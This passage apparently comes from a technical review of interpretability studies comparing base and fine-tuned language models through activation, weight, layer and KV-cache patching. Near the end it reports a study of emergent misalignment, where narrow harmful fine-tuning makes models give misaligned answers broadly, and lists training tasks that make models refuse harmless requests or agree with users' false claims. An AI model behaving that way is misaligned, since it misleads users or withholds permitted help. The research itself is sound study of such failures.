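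The heads in Group D passed none of the three tests. Prakash and colleagues call them Structure Readers because they attend mainly to tokens in the same clause as the current token. But an attention pattern shows only which tokens a head reads from, so the name is a guess about function. These heads may carry information the tests don't cover, such as which words belong to the same clause.

"Position" could mean several things, including the number of tokens from the start and the number of clauses. Prakash and colleagues ran eleven further tests on group B's position heads, changing the alternate each time. Adding filler text at the start shifts every token, but patching still produced the predicted object 35% of the time, about the same as with filler at the end (34%). Token counts therefore seem to matter little. When they added an eighth clause at the start and set the target as though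 this clause didn't count, accuracy fell to 25%, compared with 31% when the extra clause was at the end. They suggest that the model numbers the object–box pairs from the start of the text, which fits these results.

The accuracies are low, though. The best of the eleven tests reached 38%, compared with 14% for naming one of the seven objects at random. Position influences the answer, but in most cases these patches did not produce the object that position predicts.

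Two of the lowest scores came from rewording the relevant clause to "Box C contains the disk" (16%) or "the wheel is not in Box G" (18%). Prakash and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the clause also matters. The first low score has another possible explanation. The reworded clause matches the question word for word, so the model could answer by copying the next word, without using the position heads.

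### The same tests in Vicuna, Goat and FLoat

Prakash and colleagues took the heads they had selected with masks in Llama and patched the same heads in each fine-tuned model. They used 500 new examples of each test and repeated the evaluation ten times with different samples. Each group of heads kept its role in all three models. The position heads in Vicuna and Goat did about as well as Llama's, and FLoat's did better. The value-fetching heads improved in every fine-tuned model, by about 20% in Goat.

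This is good evidence that the original heads carry the same kind of information after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that the value-fetching heads became better at fetching values. The target in the object test is the right answer to the alternate prompt, and Goat already answers such prompts correctly more often than Llama (0.82 against 0.66, a relative gain of 24%). Unless the test prompts were limited to ones that both models get right, patching would transfer the right object more often in Goat even if the improvement came from earlier heads. Finding which step produced the improvement requires patching between the two models.

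Prakash and colleagues also learned new masks for the circuits they had found separately in Goat and FLoat. For each group of heads, the table shows how many were selected by the mask for that group's main role.

| Group | Information carried | Llama's circuit | Goat's circuit | FLoat's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | object | 40 of 40 | 56 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| B | position | 5 of 7 | 15 of 28 | 13 of 29 |
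| C | position | 14 of 20 | 18 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| D | not established | – | – | – |

The groups again have the same main roles. The counts don't support the stronger claim by Prakash and colleagues that the additional heads in the fine-tuned circuits "implement the exact same functionality". Outside group D, the masks selected 88% of the heads in Llama's circuit but only 65% in Goat's and 69% in FLoat's.

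The problem is clearest in Goat's group C. It shares 16 heads with Llama's and has 24 that Llama's lacks, but the position mask selected only 18 of the 40, so as few as two of the added heads might carry position. The case is stronger in group A, where the mask selected 56 heads and only 27 are shared with Llama, so at least 29 of the 41 added heads must carry the object. An unselected head could still do the same job and be redundant once the mask has patched enough of the others, but the tests don't establish a role for many of the added heads.

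### Binding IDs and the meaning of position

To answer the box question, the model must bind each object to its box so that it can later retrieve one from the other. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this binding in base models of the LLaMA and Pythia families, mainly LLaMA-30B. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name Bob's city. They proposed that the model attaches the same binding ID to both members of a pair, and answers by finding the country whose ID matches the person's.

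In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the activation for country a in pair k is approximately a sum, f(a) + b(k), where f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the binding ID. Activations for people have the same form. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second IDs by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the IDs of the two countries. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now connected each person with the other's country, such as Alice with Thailand. Swapping the people's IDs as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

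Feng and Steinhardt also changed the position information that the attention heads receive, so that the two people, or the two countries, appeared to have traded places in the text. The answers hardly changed. This seems to contradict the evidence for position heads in Llama-7B, but the results are compatible if those heads carry a pair's number in the list, as the tests with filler text also suggest. The intervention moves the tokens after the model has already tagged them, and a tag that means "second pair" stays the same wherever the token seems to be.

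### Lookbacks in belief tracking

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) later studied this kind of retrieval in more detail in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave a model stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, then asked it what one of the characters believes a container holds. They found that the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second among its kind.

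The model retrieves the answer through a mechanism called a lookback. It keeps one copy of the drink's ordering ID at the drink's token, as an address, and brings another to the last token, as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and fetches the word stored there, in this case "beer" or "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues' main experiment resembles the position and object tests. The original story's answer was "coffee". The alternate story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, and its answer was "tea". Patching in the last token's activations from the alternate story between layers 34 and 52 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct changed the answer to "beer", the drink in the original story at the position "tea" had in the alternate. After layer 56, the same patch gave "tea". The last token therefore holds a position in earlier layers and the drink in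 later ones, the same order as groups B and A in Llama-7B. They applied DCM to directions within the residual stream instead of whole heads, and patching only the selected directions had the same effect.

These stories contain only two drinks, so the pointer just has to distinguish the first from the second. A longer list is a harder test of an explanation based on position.

### Retrieval by more than position

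*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to twenty pairs and found that position alone does not explain how models retrieve an item. It compared three kinds of retrieval. In positional retrieval, the model looks for the item in a given place, such as the second pair. In lexical retrieval, it looks for the item bound to the word in the question. In reflexive retrieval, it uses a pointer to the answer word itself, stored earlier, to find that word in the text.

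The prompts are designed so that each kind of retrieval produces a different answer. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the alternate prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The last token's activation, taken just before the model retrieves the answer, is copied from the alternate run into the original run. The model then answers "jam" if the activation encodes Ann's position (second), "ale" if it encodes her name, and "pie" if it encodes a pointer to the word "pie".

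With twenty groups of items, position controlled the answer almost alone at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby groups, as if the position signal were blurred. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of the item in group i as

Yᵢ = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

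where i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and each square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 1, this mixture matched the probabilities in Gemma-2-2B's instruction-tuned version with a similarity of 0.95. A model that put all the probability on the item at i_P scored 0.44, lower than spreading it evenly over every item (0.50).

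The 0.44 understates the role of position, because that model doesn't allow for any blur in position. A model with only the bell curve term scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question asked for. Position is still a large part of the explanation, but it is no longer enough on its own for long lists.

The positional explanation may not hold for Llama-7B's seven boxes either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say the earlier evidence for position in lists of that length has low faithfulness, and the scores of at most 38% suggest the same. Their account also suggests that the three tests could have missed a pointer to the object. In "The apple is in Box F", the object comes before the label, and a transformer cannot pass information backwards from "F" to "apple". This rules out lexical retrieval, which fits the failure to find label information in groups B and C. But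 the model can store a pointer to "apple" at "F", and groups C and B could carry this pointer to the last token together with the position.

None of the three tests would detect such a pointer, because the objects in the alternate don't appear in the original. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed this directly with an alternate whose answer, "cod", was missing from the original. Patching just before retrieval did not produce "cod", because the pointer had nothing to refer to, but patching one layer later did.

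### No before-and-after comparison in the binding studies

None of these three studies of binding compares the mechanism in a base model with that in its fine-tuned version. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models, all fine-tuned to follow instructions. Feng and Steinhardt worked mainly with base models, but they found a different mechanism in the instruction-tuned Tulu-13B, which bound the letter of a multiple-choice option directly to its text without a binding ID. LLaMA-30B could not do that task, so the difference may come from the task rather than the fine-tuning.

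The belief-tracking study compares several base models with their instruction-tuned versions, but only on accuracy. In stories where neither character sees what the other does, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.87 before instruction tuning and 0.96 after. Prakash and colleagues ran the lookback experiments only on instruction-tuned models. Since both versions of Qwen2.5-14B do the task well, running the experiments on both would be a good test of whether fine-tuning preserves the mechanism.

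The evidence that binding works the same way before and after fine-tuning still comes from the Llama-7B study, whose tests cannot detect reflexive retrieval, which uses a pointer to the object. Goat's position heads did no better than Llama's, although Goat was much better at the task. Prakash and colleagues believe its value-fetching heads became better at using the same position information, and they may have, but arithmetic training could also have strengthened the pointer. Testing Llama and Goat on prompts like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, with the same objects in both inputs, could distinguish between these explanations.

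## Patching components from the fine-tuned model into the base model

Goat and Llama-7B do the box task with many of the same heads in the same roles, yet Goat gets 82% of the answers right and Llama 66%. To find the step that produces the difference, Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching (CMAP) from the fine-tuned model into the base model. For a component c, which can be one head or a whole group, the procedure is:

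1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the output of c.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, but overwrite the output of c with the saved one. Everything else computes as usual with the base model's weights.
3. Measure the patched model's performance and place it on a scale between the two unpatched models:

(F(patched) − F(base)) / (F(fine-tuned) − F(base))

A patch that raised Llama's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.74 would score 0.5, because it would close half the gap to Goat. A score of 1 means the patch transfers the whole gain, and a negative score means it lowers accuracy. Prakash and colleagues report plain accuracies, but *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalised score, which makes results from different models and tasks comparable.

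The normalised score is unreliable when the gap between the two models is small. Vicuna's accuracy on the box task is only 0.01 higher than Llama's, so five more correct answers out of 500 would move the score from 0 to 1. The scores of different components also don't have to add up to 1, because the same improvement can count towards the scores of both an early and a late head.

Other researchers have swapped larger units between models, such as whole layers or cached context, and smaller ones, such as a head's attention pattern in GPT-2.

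### Why the two models need shared coordinates

CMAP assumes that c is in the same place in the architecture of both models, which fine-tuning guarantees. It also assumes that both models write information into the residual stream in the same format, but fine-tuning could change that format. Llama's later layers process Goat's activation with Llama's weights. If Goat encoded "second box" along a direction that doesn't affect Llama's heads, the patch would remove Llama's own signal without supplying a usable replacement.

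An improvement after patching is therefore evidence by itself of preservation, in the sense that the two models' activations are interchangeable. A patch with no effect is harder to interpret. The activation format may have changed, the component may not contribute to the gain from fine-tuning, or its new output may help only in combination with another change.

The strength of the evidence from an improvement depends on which components read the patched output. The value-fetching heads act directly on the logits. Goat's LoRA did not change the unembedding matrix, so these heads had to write "apple" in a form that Llama's unembedding already turns into a high logit for "apple". Their compatibility with Llama therefore follows almost automatically from how Goat was trained.

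The position-transmitting heads are a better test because the value-fetching heads read their output through query matrices, which LoRA changed. Fine-tuning could have moved the position information in Goat to a new direction and adjusted the query matrices to match. FLoat is also a better test than Goat because full fine-tuning could have changed every matrix that reads from the residual stream.

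### Value fetchers and position transmitters

Prakash and colleagues patched one group of heads at a time from Goat or FLoat into Llama. In groups A, B and C, they patched only the heads they had selected with masks for the group's main role. They patched all of group D because they did not know its role. The table also shows how many of the patched heads are missing from the same group in Llama's circuit. For groups A to C, this count is a minimum calculated from the published overlaps.

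| Group | Patched from Goat | Not in Llama's group | Patched from FLoat | Not in Llama's group | Effect on Llama's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (value fetchers) | 56 | at least 29 | 60 | at least 33 | rises to the fine-tuned model's |
| B (position transmitters) | 15 | at least 9 | 13 | at least 6 | rises part of the way |
| C (position detectors) | 18 | at least 2 | 22 | at least 7 | no gain reported |
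| D (structure readers) | 39 | 34 | 38 | 33 | no gain reported |

Patching only the value fetchers raises Llama to 0.82, a normalised score of about 1. Patching the position transmitters gives a smaller but substantial improvement. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models transmit better information about position and represent the correct object better.

Patching Goat's position transmitters into Llama improves its performance, which is good evidence that Llama and its fine-tuned versions share a format. In the counterfactual tests, Goat's position heads did no better than Llama's, but those tests used the five transmitters selected in Llama. This patch uses fifteen from Goat, most of which were not among those five, so the improvement may come from the new heads.

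The result for the value fetchers also shows that the gain from fine-tuning doesn't require suppressing heads that interfere with the right answer. In the patched run, Llama reaches Goat's accuracy even though its other heads are all still active, including any that push the logits towards a wrong object.

### Original heads and added heads

More than half of the value fetchers in the successful patch are outside Llama's group A. Because the value fetchers were patched together, the result does not show whether the improvement comes mainly from original heads that fine-tuning strengthened or from the added ones. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both contribute, but call this speculation.

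Two further patches would help separate them. One would transfer only the value fetchers that Goat shares with Llama, and the other only the added ones. If the shared heads recovered most of the gain, "fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms" would fairly describe this step. If the added heads did, researchers would still have to check whether those heads already performed this step weakly in Llama. Goat's circuit has an accuracy of 0.77 in Llama, which suggests that some of them did.

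Replacing the outputs of all 1,024 heads in Llama with Goat's would give a score of exactly 1, because the two models are otherwise identical. A high score is therefore informative only if the patched set is small and a random set of the same size scores lower. The 56 patched heads are only about 5% of the total, but they were chosen for their direct effect on the answer, so the right comparison is with 56 other heads from the same layers.

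### Full recovery without a local change

Successfully patching the value fetchers does not show that their own weights improved. If arithmetic training had changed only one early head, the value fetchers would receive a better signal in Goat, and patching their output into Llama would still transfer the whole gain.

The result for the position transmitters is some evidence against this. If every improvement happened before group B, and all of it reached the value fetchers through group B, patching group B should recover as much as patching group A. It recovers less, so some of the gain must arise later or reach the value fetchers by another route.

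That could mean that the value fetchers' own weights improved, or that the representation at the word "apple" changed, which would affect the keys the value fetchers match and the values they copy. The missing part could also be in the 13 heads of Goat's group B that Prakash and colleagues left out of the patch, or Llama's query matrices might be worse than Goat's at using the same position signal. CMAP shows where an improvement appears in the activations, but finding the weights responsible requires a different intervention.

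### Weight Patching

Sun and colleagues copy one component's fine-tuned weights, instead of its activation, into the base model and leave all other weights unchanged. The component then receives the base model's activations as input, so it cannot pass on improvements from upstream. If performance rises, the change in that component's weights must be responsible.

The score has the same form as the one for CMAP:

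E_w(c) = average over x of (F(base with fine-tuned c, x) − F(base, x)) / (F(fine-tuned, x) − F(base, x))

For an attention head, the method copies the query and output matrices, W_Q and W_O, from the fine-tuned model into the base model. It leaves out the key and value matrices because several heads share them in many recent models, so changing them would affect more than one head. For an MLP neuron (one hidden unit of the MLP), the method copies all of the input and output weights.

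Their case study is instruction following, which has no single correct next token to measure. Sun and colleagues therefore use an *anchor vector*, a direction in the residual stream that represents following a particular instruction. They give the fine-tuned model pairs of prompts with and without the instruction, such as one to answer in capital letters, and average the difference at a fixed token position:

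v(l) = average of (z_l(with instruction) − z_l(without instruction))

Here z_l is the residual stream after layer l. They then add each layer's vector to the base model's activations and keep the one that best restores the behaviour. This vector comes from a middle-to-late layer. F(M, x) is the similarity between model M's residual stream at that layer and the chosen vector. A high score means that the transplanted weights move the base model towards the internal state for following the instruction, but not necessarily that the model follows it.

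Sun and colleagues studied six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The other IFEval tasks gave vectors too weak to use, so the results may favour instructions that the model represents in a simple way. The main models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B.

### Sources, routes and execution

Sun and colleagues also ran CMAP with the same anchor vector, so it differs from Weight Patching only in what it transplants. On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, CMAP mostly selected attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them. Weight Patching mostly selected neurons in early layers, and the two rankings overlapped little.

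Ablating a few of the attention heads that CMAP selected sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little. The heads seem to be necessary for moving the instruction signal but don't seem to be its source. Ablating the early neurons that Weight Patching selected reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more. Ablating or restoring neurons beyond the anchor layer also had large effects. Sun and colleagues propose that early neurons are the source of the instruction signal, middle-layer heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into output.

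To check the link between the early neurons and the heads, they traced which neurons supplied each of the 20 heads that CMAP ranked highest. They then compared these neurons with the ones that Weight Patching had selected directly. The overlap, averaged over the 20 heads and six tasks, was 35% in the 3B model, 34% in the 8B and 37% in the 13B. For the head that matched best, it averaged 54% to 57%.

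Models of this size have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so these overlaps are far above chance. But they are not independent confirmation, because some agreement is expected from the similarity of the methods. The tracing method multiplies each neuron's weight change by a gradient derived from the anchor vector, and the fast version of Weight Patching does almost the same.

The gradient approximation is used because testing every neuron exactly is very slow. Exact testing took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B, while the approximation took 6 and 28 seconds. The top 1,000 neurons from the two methods overlapped by 80% in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B. For larger models, the approximation can help choose candidates for exact testing, but it doesn't reliably identify the sources by itself.

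The comparison between heads and neurons is also uneven, because Weight Patching transplants all of a neuron's weights but only two of a head's four matrices. If instruction tuning improved a head by changing W_V, and so what the head copies, the method would miss it. This could partly explain why neurons look like the main source. Testing components one at a time can also miss changes that only work together. Sun and colleagues found that the early neurons act collectively, since ablating a fairly small set made performance collapse although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

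In a larger transplant, copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model restored a substantial part of its instruction following, which suggests that much of the rest of the base model can already use the new signal. The components chosen by Weight Patching did consistently better than those chosen by CMAP, as one would expect if Weight Patching is better at finding where training made its useful changes.

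The order of components may be different in entity tracking. Goat's gain can't originate in early neurons, because its LoRA did not touch the MLPs. Weight Patching would still be useful for this task, and because Llama-7B's heads don't share keys and values, all four of a head's matrices could be copied. If copying the value fetchers' weights from Goat raised Llama well above 0.66, the value fetchers themselves must have improved. If copying their activations did so but copying their weights did not, the improvement probably came from upstream.

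### Fourier coordinates that hardly transfer the gain

A head's output can contain many kinds of information, so patching the whole output doesn't show which kind matters. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) patched only the part of the residual stream that carries known variables. They used Llama-3.1-8B and questions such as "What month is four months after June?"

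Earlier research found that Llama answers these questions with its ordinary mechanism for addition. It treats June as 6, adds 4 and converts the sum to a month. The model represents each number v partly with Fourier features, which are the number's positions on several circles. On a circle with period T, v is at an angle of 2πv/T. When T = 10, for example, 3 and 13 are at the same point, so the circle encodes the last digit.

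The base model correctly answered every question whose sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of all 1,074 questions, whose sums went up to 96. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned it in two ways, both on sums up to 24. A "task LoRA", trained on the correct answers, reached 71.9%. A "geometry LoRA" was trained only to move the layer 18 activations for the starting month and the offset (the number of months to add) closer to ideal circles, with no training signal from the answers. It reached 73.3%. These scores come from the best of many settings. When Todd and colleagues instead chose the settings using a separate range of sums, both methods reached 62.8%.

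Both LoRAs made the existing circles sharper. The R² (share of variance explained) of the fit between the sum's representation and ideal circles rose by an average of 0.23 for the periods Llama uses for addition, and by about 0.04 for other periods. Sharper number representations could explain why fine-tuning improved the model.

Todd and colleagues tested this by replacing the base model's coordinates on the circles for the starting month and the offset with those from the fine-tuned model. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, a normalised score of about 0.03. Patching a random subspace of the same size raised accuracy about as much.

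They then computed the difference between the two models' activations at layer 18 for every prompt, found the k directions that captured most of this difference, and copied the fine-tuned activations into the base model along those directions only.

| Copied into the base model at layer 18 | Task LoRA | Geometry LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| 1 difference direction | 54.1% | 49.2% |
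| 16 difference directions | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| 64 difference directions | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| 64 random directions | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| fine-tuned model, for comparison | 71.9% | 73.3% |

With 64 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, the patch recovers 99% of the geometry LoRA's gain. With 16, it recovers 88%. (Todd and colleagues give 94% for this patch, because they divide by the fine-tuned model's accuracy without subtracting the base model's.)

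The experiment also shows why recovering the gain by patching at a layer does not mean that fine-tuning changed that layer's weights. The geometry LoRA changed only the MLP in layer 4, but patching at layer 18, where the weights are the same in both models, recovers nearly the whole gain.

### What the difference directions contain

To find out what the 16 directions encode, Todd and colleagues replaced each prompt's activations along them with the average over all prompts with the same sum. The base model still reached 60.5% with averages from the geometry LoRA. Averages over prompts with the same offset gave only 22.2%, worse than no patch. The useful part of the difference is therefore mainly a clearer representation of the sum, even though the offset explained more of the variance in the differences (64%) than the sum did (44%).

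The failed patch therefore shows only that the gain lay outside the coordinates that Todd and colleagues copied. The gain could still lie in the sum, which is the next step in the same addition mechanism and has its own Fourier features. By layer 18, the model may already have used the starting month and the offset to compute the sum, in which case correcting them there would be too late. Copying the sum's Fourier coordinates would test whether the gain lies outside the known mechanism or only outside the part they patched.

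A second task makes it less likely that the researchers chose the wrong variable. When text has a fixed line width, Llama has to track the number of characters in the current line, which it represents along a helix at layer 5. Disrupting the helix badly damages the model's line breaks. The average error was 13.5 characters in the base model, 4.6 with a task LoRA and 7.3 with a geometry LoRA. Although the character count is the task's main variable, copying the helix coordinates from either fine-tuned model into the base model reduced the error only to 12.9. Patching other directions or later layers recovered much more of the improvement.

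Fine-tuning can therefore make a known mechanism visibly cleaner even when that change doesn't explain the gain. Similarly, in the box task, the improvement in Llama shows that the position transmitter heads carry something useful from Goat, but not that the useful part is positional.

### Putting base activations into fine-tuned models

Patching in the opposite direction, from the base model into the fine-tuned one, tests whether the fine-tuned behaviour depends on the change in a component's output. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Their base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned. They trained three LoRA versions of it, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice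 and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

For each model, they estimated a misalignment direction from the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then patched one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and ranked the heads by how far each moved the base model along this direction. Three heads, L18H3, L21H1 and L21H4, were in the top five for all three models. Two random sets of five from the 368 candidates would share 0.07 heads on average, or about 0.26 if both sets were drawn only from the six layers that contain all the top heads.

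While each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the base model's. They did this at every token, running both models on the same text so far. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged misaligned, over nine prompts with 16 answers each.

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
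| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Replacing the selected heads removed about three quarters of the misaligned answers in the finance and sports models and two fifths in the medical model. The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets, and the selected heads did better than every set. The medical result is less certain, as the selected heads beat random heads by 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2.

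Replacing the heads did not make the answers less coherent, so it didn't reduce misalignment just by breaking the model. The number of correct answers to 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one. In a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, the same intervention hardly changed the preference between aligned and misaligned answers. These controls are useful but small, and nine prompts are too few to show how well the result generalises.

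The opposite patch had a weaker effect. Patching the five heads' outputs into the base model moved its activations about 22% of the distance along the misalignment direction for the medical model, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. These figures measure a change in activations, so they don't show that five heads are enough to make the base model give misaligned answers.

As with CMAP, the replaced outputs also reflect upstream differences, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method does not isolate which weights are responsible. They also don't show what the heads did in the base model, so a shared location isn't evidence that fine-tuning preserved the heads' function.

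There is better evidence that the fine-tuned models share a format with one another. Haseeb and Tahir patched the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tuned model into another and measured the preference for misaligned over aligned answers. On average, the patched outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the recipient's own heads. The medical heads were the poorest substitutes in the finance model, while the finance and sports heads were almost fully interchangeable.

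## Exchanging layers and cached context between base and fine-tuned models

Patching Goat's value fetchers into Llama-7B did not show whether the fetchers' new weights would help when applied to the output of Llama's own early layers. Weight Patching could test this, but only one component at a time. Running all the early layers from one model and all the late layers from the other also captures changes that help only in combination.

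### Four combinations of early and late layers

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) splits a base model B and its fine-tuned version D at the same depth, about 60% of the way through the network. U_B and U_D are the residual streams that the early layers of B and D produce at every token position, and L_B and L_D are the remaining layers. Feeding either residual stream into either set of late layers gives four combinations, two of which are the original models.

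To decide what to measure, Zhou lets both models continue the same prompt, each time with their most likely next token, until they disagree. If D prefers the token t_D at that point and B prefers t_B, the score of a combination is

Y(U, L) = logit(t_D) − logit(t_B)

Swapping in D's late layers changes this score by one amount when the early layers are B's, and by another when they are D's:

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

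Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

The interaction is C = Δ_D − Δ_B. If C is close to zero, what the late layers learned works about as well on the base model's state as on D's. If C is positive, it works better after D's early layers.

C is easy to over-interpret. It equals Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B), which stays the same if "early" and "late" are swapped. A positive C shows that the early and late changes have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, but it doesn't show which change depends on the other. C can be negative when either change is nearly enough by itself, because the second then has little to add. C can be zero even if the early layers learned something, because their contribution may simply add to that of the late layers.

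### OpenMath2 and the instruction-tuned models

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raise the logit of OpenMath2's token relative to the base model's token by 3.43 when they follow the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they follow its own. The interaction of −0.15 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An increase of 3.43 logits multiplies the odds of OpenMath2's token against the base model's by about 30, so the late layers learned something substantial that also works with the base model's early layers.

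This is good evidence that OpenMath2 and its base model are interchangeable at that depth, at least for the information these prompts need. But Zhou exchanges 13 whole layers, so the result isn't evidence about any particular circuit.

Zhou also compared seven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts, covering factual questions, reasoning, formatting instructions, conversation and safety. Tulu appears three times because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it to prefer the better of two answers. The last, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can check.

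| Fine-tuned version | C (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tulu after SFT | +0.46 | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | +1.39 | +1.27 to +1.51 |
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +1.57 | +1.45 to +1.69 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 | +1.56 to +1.74 |
| Tulu after DPO | +1.73 | +1.64 to +1.83 |
| Tulu after RLVR | +2.20 | +2.09 to +2.32 |

All seven models started from the same weights, so the differences must come from how their developers trained them. These differences don't show which part of the training matters, because the models differ in data, method and amount of training at once. The Tulu series has the same problem, since each stage also used new data.

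To test whether any further training makes late layers depend on early ones, Zhou trained the base model further on plain code or biomedical text. Both versions got a little under 5% better at predicting text from their own domain, but C on the common prompts was almost exactly zero for both. The biomedical model reached +0.28 on biomedical prompts, so whether an interaction appears can depend on the kind of prompt.

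The instruction-tuning result extends beyond Llama. C was positive in all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the instruction-tuned late layers added 0.76 logits after the base model's early layers and 2.44 after the instruction-tuned early layers, so they kept a little under a third of their effect. They made the instruction-tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases after the base model's early layers and in 51% after the instruction-tuned ones.

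A positive C could also arise if instruction tuning had merely rotated the residual stream, because L_D would then process U_B incorrectly even if both models' states carried the same information. To test this, Zhou fitted the best rotation from one model's states to the other's on half of the prompts and applied it to the rest. The average C barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. This rules out a single rotation of the whole space as the explanation, but fine-tuning could still have changed how the model encodes particular pieces of information. C was also positive at every depth where Zhou tried the split, from 40% of the way through the model to the final layer. However, it was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements as at the first.

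### The same answers, requested by nonce codes

Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and plain text with the answer spelled backwards. One version of the training data requested the format with an ordinary instruction, and the other used a meaningless code such as "DAX". To isolate the effect of this difference, the problems, target responses, LoRA settings and number of updates were kept the same. Models trained on either version produced the right format at least 99.8% of the time on new problems.

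| Base model | Run | C, ordinary instruction | C, nonce code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The nonce codes raised C in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen (95% interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 in Llama (2.11 to 6.70). The weights changed by nearly the same amount in both versions, so the codes didn't raise C just by requiring a bigger update.

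Zhou changed one part of the analysis partway through. The score compares the first token of the right response with a wrong token, which the original method chose separately for each version's prompt. The two versions had the same wrong token in only 2 of 468 cases, so Zhou switched to a shared one. Using only the logit of the right token, the difference is still 4.13 in Llama but falls to 2.15 in Qwen, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05, so the Qwen result is less secure than it appears from the headline figure.

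The direction of the effect is unsurprising. The base model's early layers can already interpret a request for JSON, so late layers trained to act on that request can use the base model's state. That state is much less useful to them when the request is a code that only the fine-tuned early layers have learned to interpret. The more useful finding is that two models fine-tuned from the same base can learn identical responses but divide the work differently between early and late layers. Comparing their outputs would not reveal this difference.

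In Llama, C is negative in five of the six runs. The codes mostly moved it from strongly negative towards zero, so it would be wrong to say that Llama's late layers came to depend on the fine-tuned early ones. Perhaps when the instruction was ordinary, the fine-tuned early layers determined the format almost by themselves and left the late layers little to add.

### Reading the prompt with one model and answering with the other

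*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) divides the computation between the two models by position in the text instead of by depth. A transformer stores the keys and values of every token in every layer to avoid recomputing them. This KV cache is the only route by which earlier tokens can influence later ones. If the base model receives the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt, it generates the answer with its own weights but from the fine-tuned model's representation of the prompt.

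Loos and Eberle patched caches in both directions in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. (Most of Qwen3.5's attention layers keep a running summary instead of a cache, so they patched the summary.) All three were already instruction-tuned, and "base model" here means the model before a further round of LoRA. They trained each on twelve tasks of three kinds:

- *Conventions*: always answering in German, writing only in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told not to.
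- *Dispositions*: agreeing with users' false claims, and broad misalignment learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.
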